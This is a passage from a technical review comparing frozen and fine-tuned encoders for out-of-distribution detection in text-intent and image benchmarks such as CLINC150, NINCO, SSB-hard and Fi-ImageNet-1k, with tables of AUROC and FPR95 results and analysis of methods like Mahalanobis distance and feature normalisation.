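That comparison is only fair if the test sets match. Xu and colleagues trained on 15,000 requests and tested on 4,500 with known intents and 1,000 without. Podolskiy and colleagues list the same sizes. Barkley and colleagues use a release of the dataset called "plus" and give no counts, but one of their results suggests the same proportion of ID requests in the test set. They report a detection accuracy of 81.8% for EC-NNK-Means, a clustering method that performed poorly. A detector that accepted every request would also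 score 81.8% on a test set with 4,500 ID requests out of 5,500.

(The same clue means that the accuracy figures in that table are not comparable across rows. Xu and colleagues' frozen BERT has an accuracy of 71.1%, lower than accepting everything would give, so they must have given the two groups equal weight.)

Ren and colleagues' test set is less clear, because they give no sizes and cite *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020) for the benchmark. *Discriminant Distance-Aware Representation on Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification Methods* (2024), which follows the same set-up, describes a dataset with 150 training sentences per intent and 1,500 out-of-domain requests. Podolskiy and colleagues' counts imply 100 training sentences per intent, or 150 if the validation and test sentences are included, so the 2024 description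 may be imprecise. But the 1,500 requests do not match the 1,000 test requests in the other papers, so Ren and colleagues' figures are only provisionally comparable.

The main conclusion does not depend on them. Podolskiy and colleagues used the known sizes and got 97.3% with fine-tuned BERT and 98.4% with fine-tuned RoBERTa. The table lists the results in order.

| Source | Encoder | Encoder changed? | Intent labels used? | Detector | AUROC |
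|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barkley and colleagues | BERT | No | No | Single Gaussian | 79.1% |
| Xu and colleagues | BERT | Yes | No | 12-layer distances | 82.1% |
| Xu and colleagues | RoBERTa | Yes | No | 12-layer distances | 84.4% |
| Barkley and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | No | No | Single Gaussian | 90.3% |
| Ren and colleagues | BERT | No | For the score | RMD | 91.98% |
| Podolskiy and colleagues | BERT | Yes | For training and score | MD | 97.3% |
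| Ren and colleagues | BERT | Yes | For training and score | MD | 97.92% |
| Podolskiy and colleagues | RoBERTa | Yes | For training and score | MD | 98.4% |

Fine-tuned BERT beat Qwen3-4B by seven points in Podolskiy and colleagues' experiments. The gap is larger when measured by area under the precision-recall curve, where the fine-tuned BERT scored 88.6% and Qwen3-4B 68.3%. With OOD as the positive class, this metric reflects how many of the requests a detector flags are really OOD. Random scoring would give about 18%, the share of OOD requests in the test set.

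The labels appear to account for most of BERT's gain from fine-tuning. Adapting BERT without labels raised its AUROC by 5.4 points, from 76.7% to 82.1%. In Ren and colleagues' tests, fine-tuning it with labels raised AUROC by 22.4 points from a similar start, 75.48%. The two results come from different detectors and training objectives. The label-free objective, telling requests from sentences in Wikipedia and books, teaches an encoder little about how requests differ from one another, so a better one might have achieved more. The likelihood ratio, which also involves fine-tuning without labels, reached 91.7% on CLINC150, but it used Llama 2 7B, a much larger model.

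Labels may also help when the encoder stays frozen, if the detection score suits the encoder. Frozen BERT with labels and RMD scored slightly above Qwen3-4B without labels, though the test sets may not be similar enough to compare. None of these papers applied RMD or a linear probe to Qwen3's features. Either would take little compute and would show how much of the remaining seven points an operator with labelled requests could recover without fine-tuning the language model.

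## ImageNet-scale tests of frozen and fine-tuned encoders

Most of the image results so far come from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which are a weak basis for general conclusions. The best detectors already score 96% to 98% on them, and some of the remaining errors come from mislabelled pictures. Testing CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 also covers only ten unfamiliar classes, all of them animals or vehicles.

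CIFAR also has few known classes. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, applied kNN to DINOv2 features and tested it on the same four OOD collections with two sets of ID data. With 100 ImageNet classes as ID, the average FPR95 was 13.4%. With all 1,000 classes, it was 28.3%. More known classes give an unfamiliar image more chances to resemble one of them. (The label-free DINOv3 results on ImageNet-200 involve only a fifth of the usual thousand.)

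The ranking of linear probes and fine-tuning on CIFAR does not reliably carry over to NINCO either. When Adaloglou and colleagues compared the two methods, fine-tuning improved out-of-distribution detection for two transformers on CIFAR but worsened it for both on NINCO.

### Three near-OOD test sets

SSB-hard has 49,000 images from ImageNet-21k classes chosen because they are close to ImageNet's 1,000 classes in WordNet, so it is near-OOD in meaning. However, an image of an unfamiliar class can also contain an object from one of those 1,000 classes. The NINCO paper examined 400 of the images and kept only the 208 that had no such object. The best FPR95 for EVA02-L, a large fine-tuned classifier, was 33.1% on the full set and 24.0% on the 208 clean images, so part of SSB-hard's apparent difficulty comes from images that contain ImageNet objects.

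NINCO avoids this problem because its creators inspected each of its 5,879 images. Zhao and colleagues describe its images as extremely similar to the ID categories. However, the images come from outside the original ImageNet collection, so a detector might still recognise some of them by style.

Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, removed most of that clue by taking their OOD images from ImageNet itself. An earlier project, ReImageNet, had relabelled all 50,000 ImageNet validation images and left 2,597 without a class. Two annotators independently examined each of these, with a description from GPT-5.4, reverse image search results, the original label, and lists of the ImageNet classes most likely to cause confusion. A third annotator joined them when they disagreed. An image counted as OOD only if the annotators agreed on a specific class outside ImageNet's 1,000.

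The annotators identified 655 images from 522 classes as OOD. Another 962 contained an ImageNet object, and the annotators could not settle on a label for the remaining 980. More than half of the OOD images show a close relative of the original label, such as a tayra labelled as a weasel or a concert tuba labelled as a French horn. Others have less closely related labels, such as a cloudy sky labelled as wool.

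Fi-ImageNet-1k is near-OOD in both meaning and style, but people had also already misclassified its images, so a typical unfamiliar image would probably be easier to detect. ImageNet's training images came from the same process and presumably contain similar errors. If some training images labeled "weasel" actually show tayras, a detector fitted to them learns to treat tayras as in-distribution.

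### ImageNet-21k encoders before and after fine-tuning

Janiak and colleagues computed MD and RMD for a range of image encoders, with ImageNet-1k as the ID data. They tested two of the encoders both before and after fine-tuning on ImageNet-1k, at the same image size. The table gives FPR95, which here is the share of OOD images wrongly accepted as ID.

| Encoder and test | MD, before | MD, after | RMD, before | RMD, after |
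|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA02-B, NINCO | 63.8% | 42.4% | 39.3% | 42.5% |
| ViT-B, NINCO | 64.1% | 40.5% | 45.1% | 42.5% |
| EVA02-B, SSB-hard | 80.5% | 76.3% | 75.1% | 80.6% |
| ViT-B, SSB-hard | 80.7% | 75.9% | 81.6% | 78.4% |

With MD, fine-tuning appears essential on NINCO, where it lowers FPR95 by more than 20 points. With RMD, it makes EVA02-B slightly worse and ViT-B slightly better. Ren and colleagues also found that the effect of fine-tuning depends on the score for CIFAR, but their fine-tuned ViT still had a clear lead with RMD.

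Both encoders had already learned from ImageNet-21k's labels before they were fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k. Another version of EVA02-B had only self-supervised pretraining, and its FPR95 on NINCO with RMD was 51.5%. Fine-tuning that version directly on ImageNet-1k gave 43.1%, although the image size also increased. Supervised training seems to have helped EVA02-B, with most of the benefit coming from ImageNet-21k rather than ImageNet-1k.

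Janiak and colleagues explain the differences between encoders by the shape of their features. The total covariance $C$ of the ID features is the sum of two parts:

$$C = S_w + S_b$$

$S_w$ measures how images vary around their class mean, and $S_b$ measures how the class means vary around the overall mean. MD is a distance that uses $S_w$, and RMD subtracts from it a second distance that uses $C$. The two distances cancel in directions where $S_b$ is small. Janiak and colleagues report that fine-tuning tends to increase $S_b$ while leaving $S_w$ much the same, which fits Ren and colleagues' suggestion that RMD has less to correct after fine-tuning.

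They also looked for a property of the ID features that would predict detection across encoders. One candidate was local intrinsic dimensionality, $m$, which estimates how many directions the features spread in around a typical image. If doubling the radius of a small neighbourhood doubles the number of neighbours, $m$ is 1, and if it quadruples the number, $m$ is 2. Another was the slope $s$ of a line fitted to the logarithms of the eigenvalues of $S_w$, in order of size:

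$$\log \lambda_i \approx a + s\,i$$

A steep slope means that images within a class differ mainly in a few directions. Across encoders, a lower $m\,|s|$ went with a lower FPR95 for MD, RMD and the single Gaussian. Janiak and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off. The known classes need to be compact when $m$ is low, because an OOD image then has few directions in which to stand out, but they can be looser when $m$ is high.

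The formula does not quite fit this interpretation. For a given $m$, a lower product means a flatter slope, which they elsewhere treat as a sign of looser classes, yet lower products correlated with better detection. The product may still be a useful predictor, but a correlation across many encoders does not establish what fine-tuning changed in these two.

### Normalising feature length

MD uses one covariance matrix for all classes, which assumes that all classes spread by the same amount. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) show that this fails badly for many ImageNet models because their feature vectors vary in length far more than the assumption allows.

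Suppose one class has feature vectors with a typical length of 30 and a standard deviation of 3 in each direction, while another has a typical length of 10 and a standard deviation of 1. If the classes are equally large, the shared variance is (9 + 1)/2 = 5. An OOD image 3 units from the second class's mean is three standard deviations away for that class, but it adds only 9/5 = 1.8 to the squared distance. An ordinary member of the first class, one standard deviation from its mean, adds the same amount.

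The remedy is to divide every feature vector by its length before computing the class means and covariance:

$$\hat z = \frac{z}{\lVert z\rVert}$$

Both classes in the example then have a standard deviation of about 0.1. The OOD image adds about 9 to the squared distance, and the ordinary image adds about 1.

For SwinV2-B, an image transformer, this change cut MD's FPR95 on NINCO from 58.2% to 31.3%. Across 44 ImageNet models, the average reduction was 10.9 points for MD and 6.0 for RMD. Some Vision Transformers did not benefit because their feature lengths were already well behaved. Müller and Hein write that the change helps less on CIFAR-100, but their average reductions over several OOD datasets are 8.4 points on CIFAR-100 and 7.6 on ImageNet. The two averages cover different sets of models.

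Müller and Hein did not compare encoders before and after fine-tuning, but Janiak and colleagues applied the same normalisation to EVA02-B. The table gives the model's FPR95 on NINCO with several scores. MD++ and RMD++ are the normalised versions of MD and RMD, and ViM is a score that combines features with logits.

| Score | Before ImageNet-1k fine-tuning | After |
|---|---|---|
| MD | 63.8% | 42.4% |
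| MD++ | 56.3% | 40.7% |
| kNN | 56.5% | 46.1% |
| RMD | 39.3% | 42.5% |
| RMD++ | 40.0% | 40.6% |
| ViM | 40.7% | 50.9% |
| MSP | 47.1% | 57.2% |
| Largest logit | 45.8% | 82.7% |

Normalisation narrows the gap for MD but leaves the fine-tuned encoder well ahead. With RMD, it turns a small lead for the encoder before fine-tuning into a tie. The choice among the other scores matters more than normalisation, since fine-tuning helps by ten points with kNN and hurts by ten with MSP. With each version's best score in the table, the results are 39.3% and 40.6%, so fine-tuning on ImageNet-1k made almost no difference.

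These figures need an independent check. Müller and Hein report 30.3% with RMD and 23.8% with MD++ for what appears to be the same fine-tuned EVA02-B, far better than the 42.5% and 40.7% in the table. They also list its accuracy as 88.7%, compared with 82.2% in Janiak and colleagues' results. The gap is even wider for the larger EVA02-L with MD++ on NINCO. Janiak and colleagues report 38.8%, Müller and Hein report 18.6%, and Rozumnyi and colleagues report 16.9%.

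The two groups that agree are more likely to be right, and the discrepancy may come from how Janiak and colleagues prepared the images. If the problem affected both versions of EVA02-B equally, the ranking could still hold. But a fine-tuned EVA02-B at 23.8% would be far ahead of the earlier version at 39.3%, so the tie is provisional.

### DINOv2 and a mixture of experts

Unlike the ImageNet-21k encoders, DINOv2 was pretrained without class labels. Zhao and colleagues tested the base-sized model with kNN, using ImageNet-1k as the ID data. Its FPR95 averaged 29.3% across four OOD collections: iNaturalist plants, SUN scenes, Places scenes and textures. The best image-text model in their comparison, a relative of CLIP, averaged 54.2%. NegPrompt, which adapts CLIP to the ID data, did better than both at 23.0%.

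When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned DINOv2 on ImageNet-1k, detection got worse on three of the four collections. The comparison is paired, but none of the four is a near-OOD test. Zhao and colleagues identify NINCO and ImageNet-O as the sets that resemble the ID classes. Places overlaps heavily with ImageNet's classes, so an encoder that got better at recognising ImageNet objects in Places scenes would appear to get worse at detection.

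Zhao and colleagues report an average FPR95 of 8.9% on NINCO and ImageNet-O with untuned DINOv2 and kNN. That is hard to accept, because the average implies at most 17.8% on NINCO, where Janiak and colleagues got 54.7% with the same size of model and the same kind of score. Even if Janiak and colleagues' figures are generally too high, Rozumnyi and colleagues found 29.3% on NINCO and 30.6% on ImageNet-O with a much larger DINOv2, using the best of 21 scores for each dataset.

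DINOv2 also shows that RMD is not the best choice for every frozen encoder. In Janiak and colleagues' tests on NINCO, it had an FPR95 of 57.7% with RMD and 42.4% with plain MD.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the harm from fine-tuning to the number of classes, which makes it hard for one network to learn all the boundaries from limited data. Their remedy, a mixture of experts, divides the work:

1. They group the ImageNet classes by their position in WordNet, then adjust the groups so that classes with similar average features are together.
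2. They replace the encoder's last transformer block with several copies of it, one per group. These copies are the experts.
3. A small linear layer, the router, looks at the features from the earlier blocks and sends each image to one expert.
4. Each expert learns to distinguish the classes in its own group, plus one extra class for everything else.

Performance stopped improving at about seven groups. Training also uses blends of two images. The blend stays closer to the original image for classes that the encoder already recognises well, to avoid blurring a good boundary. A penalty limits how much feature vectors lengthen during training. Without this penalty, blending raised the average FPR95 to 30.4%, slightly above the untuned model's.

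The experts alone cut the average FPR95 from 29.3% to 22.6%, and adding the blended images cut it to 17.0%. Training on the ID data can therefore improve on frozen DINOv2 features when both use the same kNN scoring method, although ordinary fine-tuning mostly made the features worse. These gains were again measured on the four collections that are not near-OOD.

### Fi-ImageNet-1k results by model

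Rozumnyi and colleagues tested eight supervised models with 21 scores each. Six are classifiers with all weights trained on ImageNet-1k labels. The other two are linear probes on frozen self-supervised encoders. The table gives the best result for each model, with the score chosen separately for each test and metric.

| Model | Fi-ImageNet-1k FPR95 | Fi-ImageNet-1k AUROC | NINCO FPR95 | SSB-hard FPR95 |
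|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Whole network trained on ImageNet-1k** | | | | |
| ResNet50 (no earlier pretraining) | 80.2% | 74.2% | 59.4% | 73.1% |
| SwinV2-B | 73.3% | 77.9% | 32.0% | 47.6% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 69.2% | 80.3% | 26.3% | 46.9% |
| ViT-B/16 | 69.0% | 81.4% | 24.2% | 49.9% |
| ConvNeXtV2-L | 67.8% | 83.1% | 17.0% | 41.8% |
| EVA02-L | 65.0% | 84.2% | 16.9% | 33.1% |
| **Linear probe on a frozen encoder** | | | | |
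| DINOv2-g | 68.7% | 77.5% | 29.3% | 48.5% |
| DINOv3-7B | 64.4% | 81.0% | 18.1% | 51.4% |

The DINOv3-7B probe has the lowest FPR95 on Fi-ImageNet-1k, but its lead over EVA02-L amounts to about four images out of 655. The standard error of each figure is about 1.9 points, so this is a tie. EVA02-L has the better AUROC and is also better on NINCO and SSB-hard, by 18 points in the case of SSB-hard. (Its training included ImageNet-21k labels, which cover the classes in SSB-hard, so that comparison favours it.)

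The tie also depends on choosing the right score for DINOv3-7B. Its FPR95 is 64.4% with RMD++ but 93.0% with plain MD, which is close to random scoring. EVA02-L has a lower FPR95 than DINOv3-7B with 18 of the 21 scores. An operator with no OOD examples to help choose a score would therefore be safer with EVA02-L, which also has about one-twentieth as many parameters.

The closest of the eight to a before-and-after pair involves OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/16. Using only the ImageNet class names, the frozen model had a best FPR95 of 87.0%. A version that was fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k and takes larger images had 77.1%. Labels, image size and the available scores also differed between the two, so the ten-point difference doesn't isolate the effect of fine-tuning.

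### Matching a fine-tuned model and detecting reliably

A frozen encoder can match a fine-tuned one because both are poor detectors. On Fi-ImageNet-1k, the DINOv3-7B probe and EVA02-L each accept almost two-thirds of the OOD images when the threshold is set to accept 95% of ID images. Their similar performance is useful to know when deciding whether to fine-tune, but it does not make either model reliable for inputs this close to the known classes.

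Suppose an operator receives 10,000 images, of which 100 are unfamiliar and as hard to detect as those in Fi-ImageNet-1k. At the 95% threshold, the DINOv3-7B probe would flag about 36 of the 100, and the fine-tuned EVA02-L would flag 35. The probe would also flag about 495 of the 9,900 known images, so only about one in fifteen of its flagged images would be unfamiliar. If the 100 images were like those in NINCO instead, the probe would flag 82 and EVA02-L 83. In this example, the detection rate depends far more on the test set than on the choice between a probe and a fine-tuned network.

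The frozen features may still contain most of the necessary information. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested this with eight image-text models that had no training on ImageNet labels. They used NegLabel, a score that combines the names of known and unknown classes in the same way as Fort and colleagues' CLIP test on CIFAR:

$$s(x) = \frac{\sum_c e^{\cos(z,t_c)/\tau}}{\sum_c e^{\cos(z,t_c)/\tau} + \sum_m e^{\cos(z,u_m)/\tau}}$$

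Here $z$ is the image's feature vector, $t_c$ and $u_m$ are the text vectors for known and unknown names, and $\tau$ is 0.01. A low value suggests an OOD image. The table gives FPR95 on Fi-ImageNet-1k, both averaged over the eight models and for SigLIP2-g, one of the strongest.

| Names of unknown classes | Average | SigLIP2-g |
|---|---|---|
| None (best of seven other scores) | 77.8% | 71.8% |
| WordNet names far from the ImageNet classes | 74.6% | 68.9% |
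| GPT-5.4's suggestions of similar classes | 58.6% | 51.3% |
| The correct names of the OOD classes | 13.8% | 6.0% |

With the correct names, SigLIP2-g accepted only 6.0% of the OOD images. Its features evidently distinguish a tayra from a weasel, at least when the model is given the word "tayra". No operator would have the correct list in advance, so the 6.0% indicates what information the features contain rather than an error rate achievable in practice.

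GPT-5.4's suggestions are a practical substitute. Rozumnyi and colleagues asked it for 20 easily confused neighbours of each ImageNet class, without reference to the test images. With these names, SigLIP2-g had a lower FPR95 than any of the supervised models, though it still accepted half of the OOD images as in-distribution. On NINCO, however, the suggested names did worse than the WordNet ones, with an average FPR95 of 50.4% compared with 44.9%. GPT-5.4 had also supplied descriptions that helped the annotators name the images in Fi-ImageNet-1k, so its suggestions may fit this test better than the unfamiliar classes an operator would meet in practice.

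## Few labels, narrow domains and classes already seen in pretraining

Most of the image encoders above were fine-tuned on hundreds of labelled examples per class, and their ID classes covered many kinds of object. Real applications often have fewer labels and a narrower range of classes. A pathology laboratory might have labels for only a few slides of each tissue type, and its images all look broadly alike. It may also not know whether the encoder's pretraining data included the supposedly unfamiliar classes. Each of these conditions affects whether fine-tuning helps.

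### Few labelled examples

In *Towards Few-shot Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Dong, Gao and colleagues (2023) trained a ViT, pretrained on ImageNet-21k, with 2, 4, 8 or 16 labelled images per ID class and with the full training sets. Fort and colleagues' few-shot experiment instead varied the number of labelled outliers. Dong, Gao and colleagues tested full fine-tuning, a linear probe and two methods that change the features without changing the original weights. Adapters are small trainable modules inside each transformer layer. Prompts are extra trainable vectors, ten per layer, that the network processes alongside the image patches.

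Most of their tests are far-OOD. With ImageNet, Food-101 (pictures of dishes) or Oxford Pets as ID data, the outliers were plants, scenes and textures, which they say differ mainly in domain. The nearer test uses CIFAR-100 as ID data and Tiny ImageNet, a reduced, 200-class version of ImageNet, as OOD data. The table gives AUROC for that test.

| Labelled images per class | Full fine-tuning, energy | Linear probe, energy | Adapters, energy | Prompts, energy | Full fine-tuning, kNN | Frozen encoder, kNN |
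|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 61.6% | 64.6% | 72.5% | 77.5% | 61.2% | 71.3% |
| 4 | 67.3% | 67.1% | 78.9% | 78.8% | 68.5% | 74.2% |
| 8 | 73.1% | 74.5% | 80.8% | 79.3% | 74.5% | 76.2% |
| 16 | 76.8% | 79.6% | 82.3% | 79.6% | 76.7% | 78.5% |
| All | 82.5% | 84.8% | 84.9% | 80.4% | 84.2% | 83.7% |

The two kNN columns differ only in the encoder. The frozen encoder scored ten points higher than the fine-tuned one with two images per class, and half a point lower with all the data. Its AUROC rose by 12 points without any training, because kNN had more stored images to compare with. Dong and colleagues plot the frozen encoder at about 71%, which matches its result with two images per class. Compared with that fixed figure, fine-tuning appears better from eight images per class onwards, but when both encoders had the same number of stored images, the fine-tuned one still scored lower at 16.

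Adaptation still helped when labels were scarce. With kNN on both, adapters overtook the frozen encoder at four images per class and led by 2.7 points at 16. This agrees with the LLaMA results, where low-rank adaptation on five labelled examples per class improved on the frozen 7B model. Adapters and low-rank adaptation both leave the original weights unchanged, so the problem seems to be updating every weight on a handful of images. The smaller differences in the table may not be reliable, since each cell is a single figure and the results depend heavily on which two images of a class are drawn.

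Full fine-tuning hurt detection more on the far-OOD tests. With two images per ImageNet class, the energy method scored 69.1% after full fine-tuning and 87.6% with a probe. With kNN, the fine-tuned encoder overtook the frozen one at 16 images per class and led by five points with all the data.

Once all the data were available, full fine-tuning was more accurate than a linear probe in Dong and colleagues' experiments, at 84.5% against 61.1% on CIFAR-100. They write that it clearly beats the probe in this setting, but the probe had the higher detection AUROC in 14 of the 18 combinations of score and ID dataset in their main tables. The probe's accuracy is also suspiciously low. In *Can Pre-Trained Networks Detect Familiar Out-of-Distribution Data?*, Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2023) got 75.7% on CIFAR-100 from a probe on a small ViT pretrained only on the 1,000-class ImageNet, so a better-trained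 probe might have detected more outliers too.

To recover what fine-tuning loses, Dong and colleagues concatenated the feature vectors of the original and fine-tuned encoders and trained a new linear classifier on the result. On ImageNet with two images per class, this raised the average AUROC over six scores from 73.6% to 81.1%. The plain linear probe averaged 87.1%, so not fine-tuning at all would have been better in that case.

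### Feature distortion

Dong and colleagues attribute the damage to a loss of general knowledge from pretraining. Kumar and colleagues give a more precise explanation, which they call feature distortion. They developed it to explain accuracy on shifted images of known classes and did not test detection.

Their model is a two-layer linear network with encoder $B$ and head $v$, which predicts $v^\top Bx$. If the rows of $X$ are the training inputs and $Y$ holds the correct outputs, the squared error $L$ has the gradient

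$$\nabla_B L = 2\,v\,(XB^\top v - Y)^\top X$$

Each row of this matrix is a weighted sum of training inputs. If a direction $u$ is orthogonal to every training input, then $Xu = 0$ and training never changes $Bu$. Fine-tuning therefore changes the features of inputs similar to the training data, but not those of sufficiently different inputs. The head adjusts only to the changed features.

For example, suppose the inputs have two coordinates, the correct output is $2x_1 + 2x_2$, and the pretrained encoder computes the single feature $x_1 + x_2$. The only training input is (1, 0), with output 2. A linear probe learns a head weight of 2, which is right for every input. Full fine-tuning that starts with a head weight of 0 and takes very small steps changes both layers, and ends with the feature $1.60x_1 + x_2$ and a head weight of 1.25. The prediction for (1, 0) is correct, but the prediction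 for (0, 1) is 1.25 instead of 2.

Starting from the probe's head avoids this, because no error remains to drive further changes. When Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned real networks this way, average accuracy on their shifted datasets was 68.9%, almost three points above a probe and almost ten above ordinary fine-tuning. On a dataset of animal pictures, ordinary fine-tuning moved the features of ID images by 0.0188 on average and those of shifted images by 0.0167. The theory predicts this unequal movement, but the difference was slight. Starting from the probe's head cut both distances to about 0.001.

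The harm from fine-tuning also depends on a large shift and a good encoder. On CIFAR-10.1, a close copy of CIFAR-10, fine-tuning was more accurate than a probe (92.3% versus 82.7%). It was also more accurate on the shifted animal pictures when the encoder was weaker (71% versus 66%).

Distortion could help or hurt OOD detection. In the two-coordinate example, the pretrained encoder gives (1, 0) and (0, 1) the same feature value, so no score based on that feature can tell them apart. After fine-tuning, the values are 1.60 and 1. This change spoils the prediction, but a distance score would now flag the second, unfamiliar input.

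With very few labels, though, many new images of known classes will also differ from the training images in directions that training did not affect, so the detector may flag them too. That would fit the few-shot results, although neither group tested it. The RoBERTa experiments of Chen and colleagues are closer to a test on detection. Fitting a probe before fine-tuning improved detection of new domains but worsened detection of new classes from the same domain.

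### Narrow domains

In those text experiments, features clustered by domain before fine-tuning and by class afterwards. *Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025) argues that a network must similarly lose domain information whenever it learns to classify images from a single domain, such as X-rays. Knowing that an image is an X-ray does not help the network tell one disease from another, so nothing in the training objective preserves that information.

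They state the argument in terms of mutual information, $I(a;b)$, which is the number of bits that knowing $a$ reveals about $b$. They treat an image $x$ as two independent parts, domain features $x_d$ and class features $x_y$, and assume that training minimises the information-bottleneck loss

$$L = I(x;z) - \beta\, I(z;y)$$

where $z$ is the feature vector, $y$ the class and $\beta$ a constant. The first term penalises storing information about the image, and the second rewards information about the class. The argument then has three steps:

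1. Consider only feature vectors that keep everything $x$ reveals about $y$. The second term is the same for all of them, so the best one stores the least.
2. With a single domain, the domain features reveal nothing about the class. Storing them raises the first term and gains nothing.
3. The minimum therefore has $I(x_d;z)=0$.

For instance, one bit is enough to distinguish two equally common diagnoses. A feature vector that also held one bit about the domain features would use two bits and classify no better.

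Real training need not reach this minimum, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, so they use Fano's inequality to cover partial losses. For an equal mix of in-domain and out-of-domain images, a detector with error rate $e$ must satisfy

$$-e\log_2 e - (1-e)\log_2(1-e) \;\geq\; 1 - I(d;z)$$

where $d$ records which group an image belongs to. If the features hold only 0.1 bits about $d$, at least 32% of the detector's decisions will be wrong.

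The inequality does not work in reverse. A high error rate may mean only that the score does not use information the features contain, as Yang and colleagues also concede. The loss also covers only training images, so it does not determine how a network trained on X-rays will respond to a handwritten digit. The theorem therefore makes collapse plausible but does not show that it is inevitable, as Yang and colleagues claim it is.

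Their experiments used 11 datasets: butterfly species, playing cards, colon tissue, kidney tissue, satellite images of land use, clothing, food, rubbish, diseased leaves, rocks and yoga poses. In each, they held out a random third of the classes as OOD and repeated this with five different selections. The held-out classes share the source and style of the ID data, so these are near-OOD tests. The far-OOD images came from eight other datasets, including digits, textures, scenes and chest X-rays.

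One encoder, a small DINOv2, is tested both frozen and fine-tuned, with kNN as the score each time. This gives a paired comparison of near-OOD detection on medical, agricultural and ecological images. The table shows AUROC for six of the 11 datasets.

| ID data | Held-out classes, frozen | Held-out classes, tuned | Other domains, frozen | Other domains, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colon tissue | 73.0% | 91.8% | 99.9% | 99.6% |
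| Diseased leaves | 81.4% | 96.0% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| Satellite images | 73.4% | 92.6% | 99.9% | 94.7% |
| Butterflies | 53.0% | 72.4% | 99.9% | 82.2% |
| Food | 67.5% | 69.4% | 99.6% | 83.1% |
| Rocks | 58.2% | 57.8% | 98.0% | 66.0% |

Fine-tuning improved near-OOD detection on every dataset except rocks. The gain was 19 points on colon tissue but only about one on kidney tissue, where the frozen and fine-tuned versions both scored near 60%. Far-OOD detection got worse on all 11 datasets. RoBERTa showed the same pattern, but here the near-OOD gains on colon tissue, leaves and satellite images are large enough to justify fine-tuning for an operator who mainly expects new classes from a familiar source. On colon tissue, a ResNet-50 trained from scratch with a supervised contrastive loss scored 93.4% with kNN, so even pretraining was unnecessary.

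The damage to far-OOD detection depends on the score and the network. The abstract gives an FPR95 of 53% for detecting handwritten digits with a model trained on medical images. (The evaluation code comes from OpenOOD, so FPR95 should mean the share of ID images wrongly flagged as OOD.) The detailed results for colon tissue, however, list 38.2% for digits, and 53.0% is the average over all eight far-OOD sets. Both of these figures are for a fine-tuned ResNet-50 with MSP. With MD, the same network averaged 12.5% and the fine-tuned DINOv2 averaged 0.3%, which suggests that a collapse is not inevitable.

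Yang and colleagues also propose a two-stage detector. The first stage computes an image's features with frozen DINOv2 and measures the distance to the 50th-closest ID training image. If that distance exceeds the 99th percentile for the training images, the detector flags the image as coming from another domain. Otherwise, the second stage applies an ordinary score to the supervised model's features. The table gives averages over all datasets except rocks, with fine-tuned DINOv2 as the supervised model.

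| Detector | Held-out classes, AUROC | Held-out classes, FPR95 | Other domains, AUROC | Other domains, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen, kNN | 65.1% | 79.7% | 99.6% | 0.9% |
| Fine-tuned, kNN | 75.8% | 61.9% | 91.0% | 25.4% |
| Fine-tuned, MD | 75.9% | 62.5% | 93.4% | 18.5% |
| Two stages, kNN second | 73.9% | 65.2% | 99.0% | 3.2% |
| Two stages, MD second | 76.1% | 62.1% | 99.0% | 2.9% |

With MD in the second stage, the detector kept the fine-tuned encoder's near-OOD performance and removed most of the far-OOD errors. A filter uses only one encoder for each clear case, so it avoids most of the loss that comes from averaging the two encoders, the method GNOME uses for text. Held-out classes pass the first stage, so the filter does not improve near-OOD detection, which is still poor at an FPR95 of 62%.

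The filter rejects about 1% of ordinary ID images by design, and a few odd training images can make its threshold too loose. For example, the rock collection includes what appears to be a marble countertop. With rocks as ID data and a ResNet-50 with kNN in the second stage, the far-OOD FPR95 was 52.5%, and lowering the cutoff from the 99th to the 98th percentile reduced it to 27.9%.

### Classes the encoder has already seen

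Pretraining on a wide variety of images may include the classes that a detector should treat as unfamiliar. Miyai and colleagues examined this with encoders pretrained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They took their OOD images from ImageNet's validation and test data, so the encoders had been trained on the same classes but not on those images. They trained linear probes on several ID datasets and used MSP as the OOD score. The table shows results with CIFAR-100 as the ID data.

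| Encoder and pretraining | Accuracy | AUROC vs CIFAR-10 | AUROC vs 13 ImageNet classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, with labels | 73.8% | 73.9% | 80.0% |
| ResNet-50, SwAV | 76.3% | 73.3% | 71.7% |
| ResNet-50, MoCo v2 | 71.9% | 69.2% | 49.2% |
| ViT-S, with labels | 75.7% | 75.7% | 89.5% |
| ViT-S, iBOT | 78.5% | 74.4% | 55.5% |
| ViT-S, DINO | 76.5% | 73.3% | 56.6% |

On CIFAR-10, the usual near-OOD test, the self-supervised methods SwAV, MoCo v2, iBOT and DINO scored within five points of the same network trained with labels. On the ImageNet classes, the gap reached 31 points for the ResNet and 34 for the ViT, even though the self-supervised ViTs classified CIFAR-100 more accurately.

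Class overlap explains part of this gap. With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data, SwAV trailed the ResNet trained with labels by 14.7 points on ImageNet classes, but by 1.2 points or less on images of plants and scenes that resemble ImageNet pictures but belong to other classes. MoCo v2 trailed by more than 11 points on all of these, so overlap doesn't explain its whole gap.

Miyai and colleagues suggest that pretraining with labels packs each ImageNet class into a tight cluster, which tends to fall outside the regions the probe assigns to ID classes. They suggest that self-supervised pretraining spreads the same images out, so some land inside those regions. They illustrate this with a drawing of the clusters but don't measure it.

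Full fine-tuning nearly removed the difference between pretraining methods. With CIFAR-10 as ID data, MSP gave these AUROCs against the ImageNet classes:

| Encoder and pretraining | Linear probe | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, with labels | 95.8% | 97.1% |
| ResNet-50, SwAV | 81.1% | 94.2% |
| ResNet-50, MoCo v2 | 69.4% | 93.0% |
| ViT-S, with labels | 98.2% | 99.4% |
| ViT-S, DINO | 80.0% | 99.1% |

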